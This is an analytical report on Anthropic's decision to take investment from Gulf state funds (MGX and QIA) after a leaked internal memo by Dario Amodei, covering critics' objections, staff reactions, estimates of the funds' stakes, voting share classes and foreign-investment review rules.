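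### "No bad person should ever benefit"

Amodei was surely right that this principle is "pretty difficult" to run a business on, since a company that sells software to millions of people will make some bad people richer or more productive. But hardly any of the memo's critics seem to hold it.

The critics object mostly to the Gulf governments. In *Money doesn't stink*, a polemic on a Canadian Marxist site, Sakif K. (2025) objects to "semi-feudal monarchies" that kill opposition journalists. The remark about journalists best fits Saudi Arabia, which the article wrongly names instead of Qatar as a country where Anthropic planned to seek money. The Intercept objects that a company which campaigns against authoritarian AI is partly owned by an authoritarian government. It cites US State Department reports of disappearances and arbitrary detention in the UAE, and the country's freedom score of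 18 out of 100 from the research group Freedom House.

A narrower rule might be that Anthropic will not sell shares directly to a government that imprisons people for criticising it. Some cases would be hard to decide, but the rule would clearly exclude the UAE. A board could apply it to a list of proposed investors without judging the character of every customer and shareholder.

Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer in 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its stake in the company. The proceeds were going to FTX's creditors, so the refusal cost Anthropic little or nothing. It shows that the company could turn away a particular government, but not that it could afford to do so regularly. Refusing an investor who offers several billion dollars to Anthropic itself would be much harder.

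A defender could reply that Gulf states would still find ways to benefit under even a narrow rule. Phenomenal World notes that they have been investing in American technology for two decades. They can profit from Anthropic indirectly through other companies and funds, and after a stock market listing they can buy its shares from anyone. But a rule about whom Anthropic deals with directly can still be worth having even if it doesn't cut off every indirect benefit, just as it is reasonable to refuse to sell a gun to a violent neighbour who might get one elsewhere.

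The critics also want such a rule for two different reasons. Sakif K. is mainly concerned about human rights and associating with murderous governments. The Intercept adds that Abu Dhabi's stake conflicts with Anthropic's particular mission. Amodei's remark about bad people addresses only the first reason, and only in an exaggerated form. To answer the second, he has to rely on the difference between shares and chips. He cannot call the narrow rule unworkable, only too expensive, so the argument returns to how much the money was worth.

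### Does taking the money show that Anthropic was insincere?

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing and deploying AI. The Intercept pointed out that the paper discussed China at length and did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. On 28 May Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round that included MGX.

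Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who studies AI and security, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi, like China, uses AI surveillance extensively. He saw Abu Dhabi's part-ownership of Anthropic as a sign that the company's arguments against authoritarianism reflected a "cynical policy position" more than a real commitment to democracy. In his view, AI companies talk about national security partly because it makes the government less likely to regulate them.

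The memo is some evidence that Anthropic's public position was more than a pose. Amodei was writing privately to colleagues on Slack, where he had less reason to keep up a pose, and he still treated the power of authoritarian governments as a serious danger and the investment as regrettable. But many of his colleagues had presumably joined because they believed in the mission, so he had an audience to convince there too. Anthropic's opposition to Gulf data centres is also ambiguous. It denied the company a possible source of computing power, but a ban would have hurt OpenAI, which had plans there.

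A defender might say that China and the UAE are different cases, because China has companies that can build leading models and the UAE is an American security partner. Those are reasonable grounds for treating Chinese power as the greater danger, but the distinction is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own language, which is about authoritarian governments in general. In its reported public replies, the company did not argue that some autocracies are safe enough to have as shareholders. It is unclear whether Amodei has defended the Gulf investments at length in public.

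Tokson generally agrees with Anthropic about restricting exports of processors to China, though he doubts its motives. A bad motive would not make the policy wrong, but it would matter more when judging whether to trust the company's claim that its investors have no influence over it. Anthropic's reticence makes that claim harder to trust. Amodei told his staff frankly about the downsides, including soft power, but outsiders know what he said only because someone leaked the memo.

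## What is known about how Anthropic's staff reacted?

Hardly anything is known directly about how staff reacted. WIRED's account quotes Amodei but no employee's response to him. If a discussion followed on Slack, nobody has published it. No current or former employee is known to have praised or attacked the decision in public, and no petition, open letter or resignation over it is known.

That leaves indirect evidence. It makes a large and lasting revolt unlikely, but it can't show how many people were unhappy.

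### Later reporting

Several journalists have interviewed Anthropic employees since the memo, so a serious dispute over Gulf money could have come to light. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile published by The Information in August 2026, draws on accounts from current and former staff. It includes some fairly irreverent talk, such as a joke among employees that Amodei suffers from "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after the Twitter handle of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The profile also quotes the memo and lists the Gulf investment among the concessions Amodei has made to stay ahead of competitors, but it gives no employee's opinion of the decision.

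The same profile says that in 2018, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei proposed requiring any company or government that wanted access to artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most tasks) to follow democratic and human rights norms. Other leaders objected that OpenAI had no expertise in judging governments, and the proposal failed. The colleagues who left with him to found Anthropic may well have remembered this, and it might have made some of them uncomfortable with the memo, but none is known to have brought it up in 2025.

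*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with three former employees and two people familiar with the company about its struggle to keep a safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes at length from a Washington Post article for which more than a dozen people were interviewed. One of them, who left Anthropic in 2026, described a pervasive belief that the company may gather great power because it will use that power responsibly. This criticism of the company's general reasoning would apply to the memo, but the former employee doesn't make that connection in the quoted extracts.

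This silence is weak evidence against a big, long-running dispute, and hardly any evidence about a short argument in July 2025. The reporters were mostly writing about other things a year or more later, and many of the people they could have asked were newcomers. An employee who joined in late 2022 remembers about forty people in the office, and by November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan.

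### What the leak can show

The motive of the person who gave the memo to WIRED is unknown. They might have hated the plan and hoped to stop it, thought the memo showed Amodei's honesty, or simply enjoyed talking to reporters.

One leaker is also a very small sample. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of leaking a document, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose 1,000 people could read the memo, and each unhappy reader had a 1 in 200 chance of sending it to a journalist. The chance of a leak would be about 10% with 20 unhappy readers and about 78% with 300. So if only unhappy people leaked, the leak would be decent evidence that many people were unhappy.

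If contented readers also leak, but less often, with a chance of 1 in 500 each, the chance of a leak becomes 87% with 20 unhappy readers and 95% with 300. A leak is then almost as likely in a contented company as in a discontented one, so it reveals very little about the mood. All these numbers are invented to illustrate that inferring unhappiness from a leak depends on how often people leak for other reasons.

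Anthropic's later history suggests that they sometimes do. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei apologised in March 2026 for another leaked internal memo, in which he had called OpenAI's employees "gullible". Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US military over the use of its models. In that memo Amodei was attacking a rival, not asking staff to accept an unpleasant compromise, though the leaker may have disliked his tone.

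On the other hand, leaking seems to have been a breach of trust at Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, writes that Amodei openly discussed his thoughts on Slack and trusted employees to keep them confidential. Breaking that norm is a fairly serious step, so it is somewhat more likely that the leaker had a grievance than it would be at a company where leaks are common, though that would still be only one person's grievance.

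The memo's form also doesn't show how widely staff objected. Even if Amodei was answering complaints he had already heard, he might have written the same text for a few worried colleagues as for hundreds. Its length doesn't suggest an emergency, since he routinely explains his thinking to staff.

### The resignation statements

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 after about two years, so he was there when Amodei posted the memo. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma published his farewell letter to colleagues, which does not mention the Gulf, investors or fundraising.

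Nothing public connects Sharma's departure with Gulf money, though his last day, 9 February, was in the same month that MGX joined an Anthropic funding round. He writes in the letter that people in the organisation "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which could be read as a reference to the memo. A footnote to that line refers to two internal documents he had written, one about planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds" and one about strengthening the safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He writes that he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevent it. Either document might touch on investors, but judging by their titles, they are more likely to be about how the company plans and holds itself to account.

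Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was much more public. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his main charges. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. Neither Nolan's account of his statement nor the opening reproduced by Harici, a Turkish news site, mentions Gulf funding.

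Coxon's complaint overlaps with the memo. Amodei wanted the money so that Anthropic could stay on the frontier, and Coxon objected to the race to be there, which is a reason to object to the money that pays for it. But Coxon is not known to have said so publicly, and he probably wasn't among the memo's first readers. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he quit two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his to keep. Technology companies usually make new employees wait a year for this. If Anthropic did the same, Coxon joined in about November 2025, some four months after the memo.

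VKTR reported the reasons a few other people gave for leaving in early 2026. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur both said they were leaving to "start something new". Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, became head of preparedness at OpenAI and wrote about the extreme risks of AI. He is unlikely to have left out of disgust at Gulf money, because OpenAI had been working with MGX for over a year.

Most employees who leave never publish a reason, so someone may have resigned over the memo without telling anyone outside the company.

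### How staff disagree with Amodei

Employees had several places on Slack to object. Many keep personal channels as open notebooks, and Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, has said staff are encouraged to use them to argue with Amodei, according to *Anthropic's head of growth says the company culture is so open*. A person close to Amodei told The Information that anyone can argue with him on Slack and he will reply "in good faith as a peer". He also answers employees' questions in his own channel.

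An executive and a friend of the chief executive have reasons to make the company sound open, but a former employee with serious misgivings partly agrees with them. Vendrov (2026), who worked there between October 2022 and May 2023, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that the leadership was very responsive to criticism. On a smaller matter, when the company surprised staff with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack the next day that it set the wrong tone and he would have preferred rice and beans.

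But Vendrov's doubts mostly stayed private. He felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments because the other side's case was very persuasive. He concluded that he had to work harder and find stronger evidence. His experience suggests how unease about Gulf money could have persisted after an open debate. An employee might dislike the idea of a monarchy owning part of the company, lose the argument to a chief executive who had already thought through the objections, and stop objecting without feeling any better about the investment.

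Vendrov was a junior employee at Anthropic two years before the memo, when the company was much smaller. He wrote his essay from memory and warns that he chose emotionally intense moments. The essay is good evidence that Anthropic staff can have private doubts and stay quiet in public, but not that this happened in July 2025.

Sharma's letter hints that the internal channels needed work. He was especially proud of his recent efforts to help the company live up to its values through "internal transparency mechanisms". He doesn't describe these mechanisms, and it is unclear whether staff could have used them to question a decision about investors.

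The former employees who spoke to the Washington Post did so anonymously, to avoid retaliation from the company. This is compatible with what Avasare says, since people can argue freely with their boss and still be afraid to talk to a newspaper. At a company like that, outsiders would have difficulty telling whether staff had argued fiercely about the memo or not at all.

Emoji reactions to the memo, if staff left any, may be the closest thing to a poll of their views. Vendrov remembers colleagues using emoji reactions to agree with Slack posts. Nobody has published a count, and it would be a biased measure because Slack shows who reacted and the chief executive wrote the memo.

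### Why silence is hard to read

Anthropic's employees do speak in public on other subjects. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Nolan reports that when Coxon resigned, two current employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed some of his claims. If hundreds of employees had felt as strongly about Gulf money as they later did about automated research, some sign would probably have emerged, so the lack of any letter about it is slight evidence that they did not.

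The comparison is not quite fair, because the July letter addressed the whole industry, and Hubinger and Marks were repeating a danger that Anthropic itself warns about. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By contrast, an employee who publicly criticized the Gulf investment would have been opposing a decision that the chief executive had made and explained to staff in confidence.

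Confidentiality agreements are an obvious reason for silence. Sharma says they bind him, and Vendrov chose stories he thought would respect the spirit of his own agreement. Until WIRED published parts of the memo, an employee could not have criticised it in detail without discussing an internal document. After that, anyone could have commented on the published passages, but the agreements might still have covered colleagues' written replies to the memo.

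Shares give employees a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic was discussing a valuation of $150 billion when Amodei posted the memo. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026, before falling back towards $1 trillion. Coxon evidently thought shares affect what people are willing to say, since he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the valuation.

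Equity may influence staff for reasons other than simple greed. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and told him that all the co-founders had done so. He agreed, though he wasn't sure whether the job depended on it. Someone who has made such a pledge can want the shares to rise so that charities receive more, and may find it easier to forgive a deal that raises their value.

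Many employees may have agreed with Amodei. The Washington Post reported that the company screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. People who passed it were likely to share his belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and the case for Gulf money follows fairly easily from that belief. But the Post also lists the need to limit China's AI development among the beliefs that staff treat as obvious. Someone who took the job partly out of fear of authoritarian AI could have found the memo harder to accept than an ordinary technology worker would.

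Other employees may have disliked the decision but thought it minor. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to make sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) does what people intend. An employee who shares that view has little reason to protest publicly about a minority shareholder with no vote.

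## Which Gulf funds invested, how much, and was their money needed?

Qatar's fund, QIA, was the first to invest. On 2 September 2025, six weeks after the memo, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion in a round led by three American firms, ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed. The announcement named QIA among the "significant investors" but did not list MGX.

MGX invested in February 2026 as one of five co-leaders of a $30 billion round. Coatue, an investment firm, and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, led the round. Anthropic (2026) again named QIA, this time among thirty other significant investors.

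On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced a third round, of $65 billion. A copy of the announcement on GIC's website lists MGX but not QIA. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA also took part. Both can be right, because Anthropic named only the investors it considered significant.

Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq in November, selling shares at $83 each. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* cites a Bloomberg report that MGX bought more shares in the listing. It is not publicly known whether QIA did. At the same time, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately. Its closing notice (Anthropic 2026) names the seven buyers, all chip or cloud companies and none a Gulf fund.

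The table lists the four events. The first three valuations are post-money, meaning that they include the new money. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the last valuation, which is based on the offer price, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the last revenue figure.

| Date | Anthropic raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Gulf state funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion | QIA |
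| 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | MGX (co-leader), QIA |
| 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | MGX, QIA |
| 20 November 2026 | $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | about $81 billion | MGX |

Anthropic's announcements don't give the amount either fund invested. One number is useful for estimating MGX's investment, but there is none for QIA.

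### How much of Anthropic does MGX own?

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at $97.17 a share, the closing price on the first day of trading. An unrealised gain is what the shares are worth minus what the investor paid for them. It can't be larger than the whole value of the shares, so MGX must have held at least

$20 billion ÷ $97.17 ≈ 206 million shares.

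MGX's minimum comes to about 1.5% of Anthropic. The prospectus of 10 November, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), expected 13.09 billion shares to be outstanding after the listing. Anthropic sold 302 million more than it had planned then, which makes 13.39 billion. That count may not include the 313 million shares in the private sale, but adding them would only raise the total to 13.70 billion and leave the percentage about the same.

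The $1.5 trillion valuation uses a larger share count, roughly 18 billion, because it includes stock options and shares promised to employees. With that count, the minimum is 1.1%.

MGX's actual stake is larger than the minimum because it paid something for its shares. The less it paid, the closer its stake is to that minimum. The spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had helped keep the average entry valuation attractive, which suggests that MGX bought much of its stake cheaply.

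By either measure, the stake is much smaller than those of Anthropic's big corporate backers. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). But the Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian) reported that MGX would rank among the largest institutional investors, excluding strategic shareholders and founders (*Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元*, 2026).

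The $20 billion is also based on the share price on a very good day. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day, which would have reduced MGX's gain by at least $1.7 billion.

### Where did MGX's first shares come from?

MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February round, according to Varghese. Neither Anthropic's September list nor the funding history in Forge's *Anthropic stock* names MGX as an investor before then. MGX could have bought shares from an existing holder, joined an earlier round as an investor too minor for Anthropic to name, or taken over the shares ATIC bought in the 2024 FTX sale. The last would not be surprising, since Mubadala is linked to both MGX and ATIC.

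No public document settles this, but the size of the gain is a clue. Calculating it means comparing share prices from before and after the listing, and Anthropic seems to have split its shares in between. Forge gives a price of $589.01 a share for the May round, but the November price was only $83, even though the company had become more valuable.

A ten-for-one split fits the figures well. At $589.01 a share, a valuation of $965 billion implies 1.64 billion shares, or 16.4 billion after such a split. Adding the 1.42 billion new shares that Anthropic sold in November and multiplying by $83 gives $1.48 trillion, close to the reported $1.5 trillion. The split also fits the 15x gain in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). The March 2025 price of $56.09 would become $5.61 after the split, and $83 is 14.8 times that.

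In the new units, investors paid about $25.91 a share in February 2026 and $58.90 in May. By the close of the first trading day, each dollar invested in February was worth $3.75, and each dollar invested in May $1.65.

If MGX made its whole gain on shares it bought in February, it would have had to invest about $7.3 billion, nearly a quarter of the round. That is a lot for one of five co-leaders, since the round also included two leaders above them, thirty other named investors, and part of an earlier commitment from Microsoft and Nvidia. If MGX made some of the gain on shares bought in May or at the listing, it would have had to invest even more.

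If MGX instead took over ATIC's shares at their original cost, its gain on them at the first day's close would have been more than $15 billion. ATIC paid about $30 a share, or $3 in the new units, for what would now be 166 million shares, and these were worth about $16 billion at that close. MGX would then have needed only about $1.6 billion of February shares to reach a gain of $20 billion, and its total stake would have been around 1.7%.

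This second explanation is more plausible, and it agrees with UAE Preferred, which describes the February investment as building on one from 2024. But it is an inference, because a large early purchase from another shareholder would produce much the same gain. If MGX did take over ATIC's shares, most of Abu Dhabi's profit on Anthropic comes from a purchase that brought Anthropic no money and was made more than a year before the memo.

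Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, paid $50 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If he had paid the same price per share as ATIC, they would be worth about $1.6 billion. He may have paid less per share, the $3 billion may include other shares, or the figure may be too high. If he did pay ATIC's price and his figure is right, ATIC's shares would be worth about $30 billion, and MGX could not hold all of them with a gain of only $20 billion.

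### Did other Gulf states invest?

Sajwani's money is private. Anthropic's announcements name only two Gulf state funds, QIA and MGX, and none from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, likewise lists sovereign wealth funds only from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

That makes a large direct Saudi or Kuwaiti investment before the listing unlikely, though a small one could have gone unnamed. Indirect investment is much harder to rule out, because several of Anthropic's investors, such as Blackstone and General Catalyst, manage other people's money, and the announcements don't identify their clients.

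Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that MGX raised close to $50 billion for a fund, with Abu Dhabi relying on outside investors for the first time. Varghese says the fund has already invested in 14 companies. If Anthropic is one of them, other governments could own part of Anthropic through MGX. Since 19 November, those governments have also been able to buy Anthropic's ordinary shares on the Nasdaq.

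### Did Anthropic need the money?

Amodei claimed in the memo that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without access to Gulf capital. The amounts that other investors supplied in the sixteen months between the memo and the listing are a fairly good guide to whether Anthropic needed money from MGX and QIA, though nobody can know what would have happened without it.

In July 2025 Anthropic was in talks to raise up to $5 billion. In September it raised $13 billion, at a higher valuation than the $150 billion discussed in July. Without QIA's money, the round would have fallen short of $5 billion only if QIA had supplied more than $8 billion. That is very unlikely, because Anthropic listed QIA alongside eighteen other investors, below the three that led the round.

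Within nine months of the memo, the companies that sell Anthropic its computing power had offered it up to $80 billion, a sum on the scale of the "$100B or more" that Amodei had seen in the Middle East. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025 and up to $25 billion from Amazon in April 2026. Google committed up to $40 billion more that April, according to Nolan.

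Much of the Amazon and Google money depended on milestones. The funding also came with obligations, as Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service and more than $100 billion on Amazon's. Turning down Gulf money to protect its independence would have made Anthropic depend even more on its suppliers.

If MGX did take over ATIC's shares, it contributed at most about 6% of the $108 billion raised in the three private rounds. The rest of its gain limits how much it can have invested since. Shares bought in May earned the least per dollar of any private round, so even if all of the remaining gain came from them, MGX would have invested about $6.7 billion. QIA's contribution is unknown.

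Suppose the two funds supplied a quarter of all three rounds, or $27 billion, which is a deliberately high estimate. Mowshowitz found in the October prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion on hand. Without the $27 billion, it would have had $104 billion. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026, so Anthropic could have paid them from the remaining cash, before counting any revenue. It was also no longer spending down its investors' money, as Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion.

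The listing then brought in about $117 billion after fees. Gulf News cited a Bloomberg report that investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer. Investors often order more than they expect to receive, so real demand was lower, but Anthropic could surely have sold MGX's portion to someone else. Strong demand also pushed the price to $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

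However, Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure and spread over many years. $131 billion looks less comfortable by comparison, and a supplier deciding whether to build data centres for Anthropic will care how much cash Anthropic has. Investor demand also had limits. Parekh describes talk of a $2 trillion valuation about six weeks before the roadshow, after which major investors pushed for closer to $1 trillion.

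Gulf money could also have helped without being necessary, because more bidders usually mean a higher price. In February Anthropic sold about 7.9% of itself for $30 billion. If losing the Gulf bidders had lowered the price by 10%, it would have had to sell about 8.7% to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders, including employees, would have been slightly poorer, but Anthropic would have had just as much to spend on chips. MGX's name may also have encouraged other investors to join, though there is no evidence of this, and by February they seem to have needed little encouragement.

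So the memo's claim looks wrong in hindsight, at least from February 2026 onwards. Amodei was right that the Gulf had enormous sums to invest. EnterpriseAM's *MGX is in on Anthropic as the AI company races OpenAI* reports that MGX alone aims to deploy up to $100 billion a year. But Anthropic turned out to need rather little Gulf money. The case against the memo's claim is weaker for the autumn of 2025, when the company was smaller and had not yet received most of the cash it later held.

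### What could Amodei have known in July 2025?

Amodei wrote the memo before any of this happened. Anthropic was losing money, and OpenAI already had MGX as a partner. Anthropic's previous round, in March 2025, had valued it at $61.5 billion, and some investors thought even that was steep. Faisal, citing TechCrunch, writes that it was by far the highest valuation the venture firm Notable Capital had invested at in its 25 years. At the time of that round, Anthropic was trailing OpenAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its cheap and capable R1 model weeks earlier.

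It would have been reasonable to doubt that such investors could supply tens of billions of dollars more. Amodei also had to consider that revenue might stall or enthusiasm for AI might fade. In that case, a Gulf fund could have kept Anthropic competitive when venture capital firms would not invest.

Some of the good news was foreseeable, though. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its annualized revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. It was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so someone extending the trend would have predicted $10 billion a year later and $100 billion at the start of 2027. Revenue actually reached about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Betting a company on another two years of tenfold growth would have been rash, but Amodei, who had helped discover the scaling laws, was better placed than most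 to take the trend seriously.

The $150 billion valuation under discussion that July also suggested strong demand. Anthropic could have tested that demand by seeking offers from all other investors first and turning to the Gulf only if they fell short. A sovereign wealth fund might not have agreed to wait, and might have asked for more if Anthropic came back when it badly needed the money. Still, by the time QIA's money arrived in September, the round was more than twice as large as the one discussed in July.

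## What rights did the Gulf funds get, and were the memo's limits kept?

The Gulf funds seem to have gained very little formal power. Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold almost all of that power, and there is no public evidence that the company broke any of the limits Amodei set in the memo. But outsiders can check only some of those limits. Anthropic would find it hard to hide a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, but could very easily keep an investor's private request secret.

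### Who controls the votes?

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, the company calls its structure "novel". It has five classes of common stock, and three of them carry votes but no share of the profits:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
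| N | Mainly "strategic business partners" | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many shares other people own. If all the Class A shares together have *V* votes, the Class F share has (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *V*, or about 1.004*V*, so the founders would narrowly outvote an investor who bought every Class A share.

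The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four through separate rights, which it has held since February 2026, according to Zinner. Sitting trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, so buying shares doesn't give an investor a say in that choice either.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

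The founders' share matters so much because the founders own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Amodei's holding at about 2%, and each of the other six founders' at roughly the same. MGX, Abu Dhabi's fund, has an estimated stake of 1.5% to 1.7%, so if votes had followed ownership, it would have had nearly as many as Anthropic's chief executive.

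### Which shares do MGX and QIA hold?

MGX almost certainly has some voting shares. Anthropic sold only Class A shares to the public in November, and Varghese cites a report that MGX bought more shares in that offering.

The shares MGX already had are probably Class A too. Anthropic says Class N holders are mainly strategic business partners, which fits a chip supplier better than an investment fund. But there may be exceptions. If some of MGX's shares came from the 2024 FTX sale, they had no votes at the time, and Anthropic could have turned them into Class N. The same reasoning suggests that QIA holds Class A shares, but QIA has no known purchase in the listing to support this.

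It is slightly odd that the Abu Dhabi fund has a vote when Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, do not. They hold non-voting Class N shares, as do the chip and cloud companies that bought shares privately in November. Someone who took "purely financial investment" to mean non-voting shares, like the ones Bankman-Fried got, would have to conclude that Anthropic did not meet that standard.

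The vote isn't worth much, though. Amazon and Google hold about 28% of Anthropic's outstanding shares between them. If all of that is Class N, fewer than 10 billion Class A shares remain. MGX has at least 206 million shares, so if they are all Class A, it holds slightly over 2% of that class. Class A carries 49.9% of the general vote, which leaves MGX with

0.499 × 2.1% ≈ 1%.

The figure might be as high as 1.5% after allowing for a somewhat larger stake and for other suppliers' Class N shares. MGX can't win a general vote with that unless the founders agree, even if every other Class A shareholder supports it.

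American securities rules require a company to list in its prospectus anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Neither MGX nor QIA is known to appear in Anthropic's list, and MGX's estimated holding is less than half that threshold.

QIA is harder to rule out because nobody has published the size of its stake. Five per cent of Class A would be roughly 485 million shares, worth about $47 billion at the close of the first trading day. When QIA first invested, in September 2025, Anthropic's share price was probably $12 to $14 in today's share units. Buying that many shares at that price would have cost about $6 billion or more, close to half of a round led by three other investors. QIA could have built up that stake over three rounds, but the later shares cost much more. A stake above 5% therefore seems unlikely.

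### Rights from contracts

A shareholder can also get rights from a contract, as Anthropic's biggest suppliers did. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Broadcom agreed to provide up to $42 billion in notes that cover the rent on chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic takes them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

The financing agreements Rijo lists among the exhibits to the prospectus are with Broadcom, Google and Amazon's cloud business, and none is with a Gulf fund. On the published evidence, Anthropic has much more reason to worry about offending its American suppliers than the Gulf funds. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company, and the same caution should apply to the Gulf funds.

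The exhibits also include a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. Amazon's reported holding of 14.6% is above that, but the figure leaves out employees' options and other promised shares. Counting those would lower Amazon's stake to about 11%, so the cap may well be measured that way. No similar cap on MGX or QIA is known, and their stakes were probably too small to need one.

Before the listing, investors in Anthropic did not necessarily get a vote. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, cites an Amazon quarterly report recording that the company's $8 billion of convertible notes were turning into nonvoting preferred stock. Private investors usually buy preferred stock because its holders are paid before common stockholders if the company is sold or closes. In at least one earlier round, Anthropic sold both voting and nonvoting preferred shares. It is not clear which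 of the two MGX and QIA bought.

Anthropic also filed an investors' rights agreement. In American start-ups, an agreement of this kind usually gives the larger investors three things:

- regular financial reports;
- the chance to buy enough new shares in later rounds to keep their percentage;
- the company's help in registering their shares for public sale.

The first two rights normally end when a company goes public. MGX and QIA would normally have signed such an agreement, and if they did, they probably saw Anthropic's accounts before the public could. That access would count as purely financial in the ordinary sense, since an investor can't value a company without its accounts. A right to buy new shares could also explain why both funds kept investing, but the price rose so quickly that they had reason to buy more anyway.

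MGX's directors noted Anthropic's strong revenue growth at their October 2026 board meeting. This isn't evidence of private access, because the press had been reporting the revenue for months and Anthropic published its prospectus that same month.

Neither fund is known to have a seat on Anthropic's board. A prospectus has to name the company's directors, so an outsider could check this. It is easier to miss a board observer, who attends meetings without voting, or a side letter, which is a private agreement that gives one investor extra terms. A prospectus must describe significant dealings with directors, executives and holders of more than 5%, but a fund with 2% falls outside that rule. Anthropic would have to file a side letter as an exhibit only if it mattered to shareholders in general, and a promise to brief MGX twice a year probably wouldn't.

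So the lack of a known side agreement is reassuring evidence that the funds got nothing large, such as a veto or a right to use Anthropic's models on special terms. It is much weaker evidence that they got no small courtesies.

### How CFIUS treats passive investors

CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, can examine any purchase that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Its rules normally exempt a holding of 10% or less of the voting shares if the investor is purely passive.

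Since 2020 the committee has also been able to review some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Anthropic probably counts as one. But the committee's power over a minority investment in such a company depends on the rights that come with it. The investor must get at least one of the following:

- access to important technical information that isn't public;
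- a board seat, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone to the board;
- involvement in decisions about the technology or the data, beyond voting its shares.

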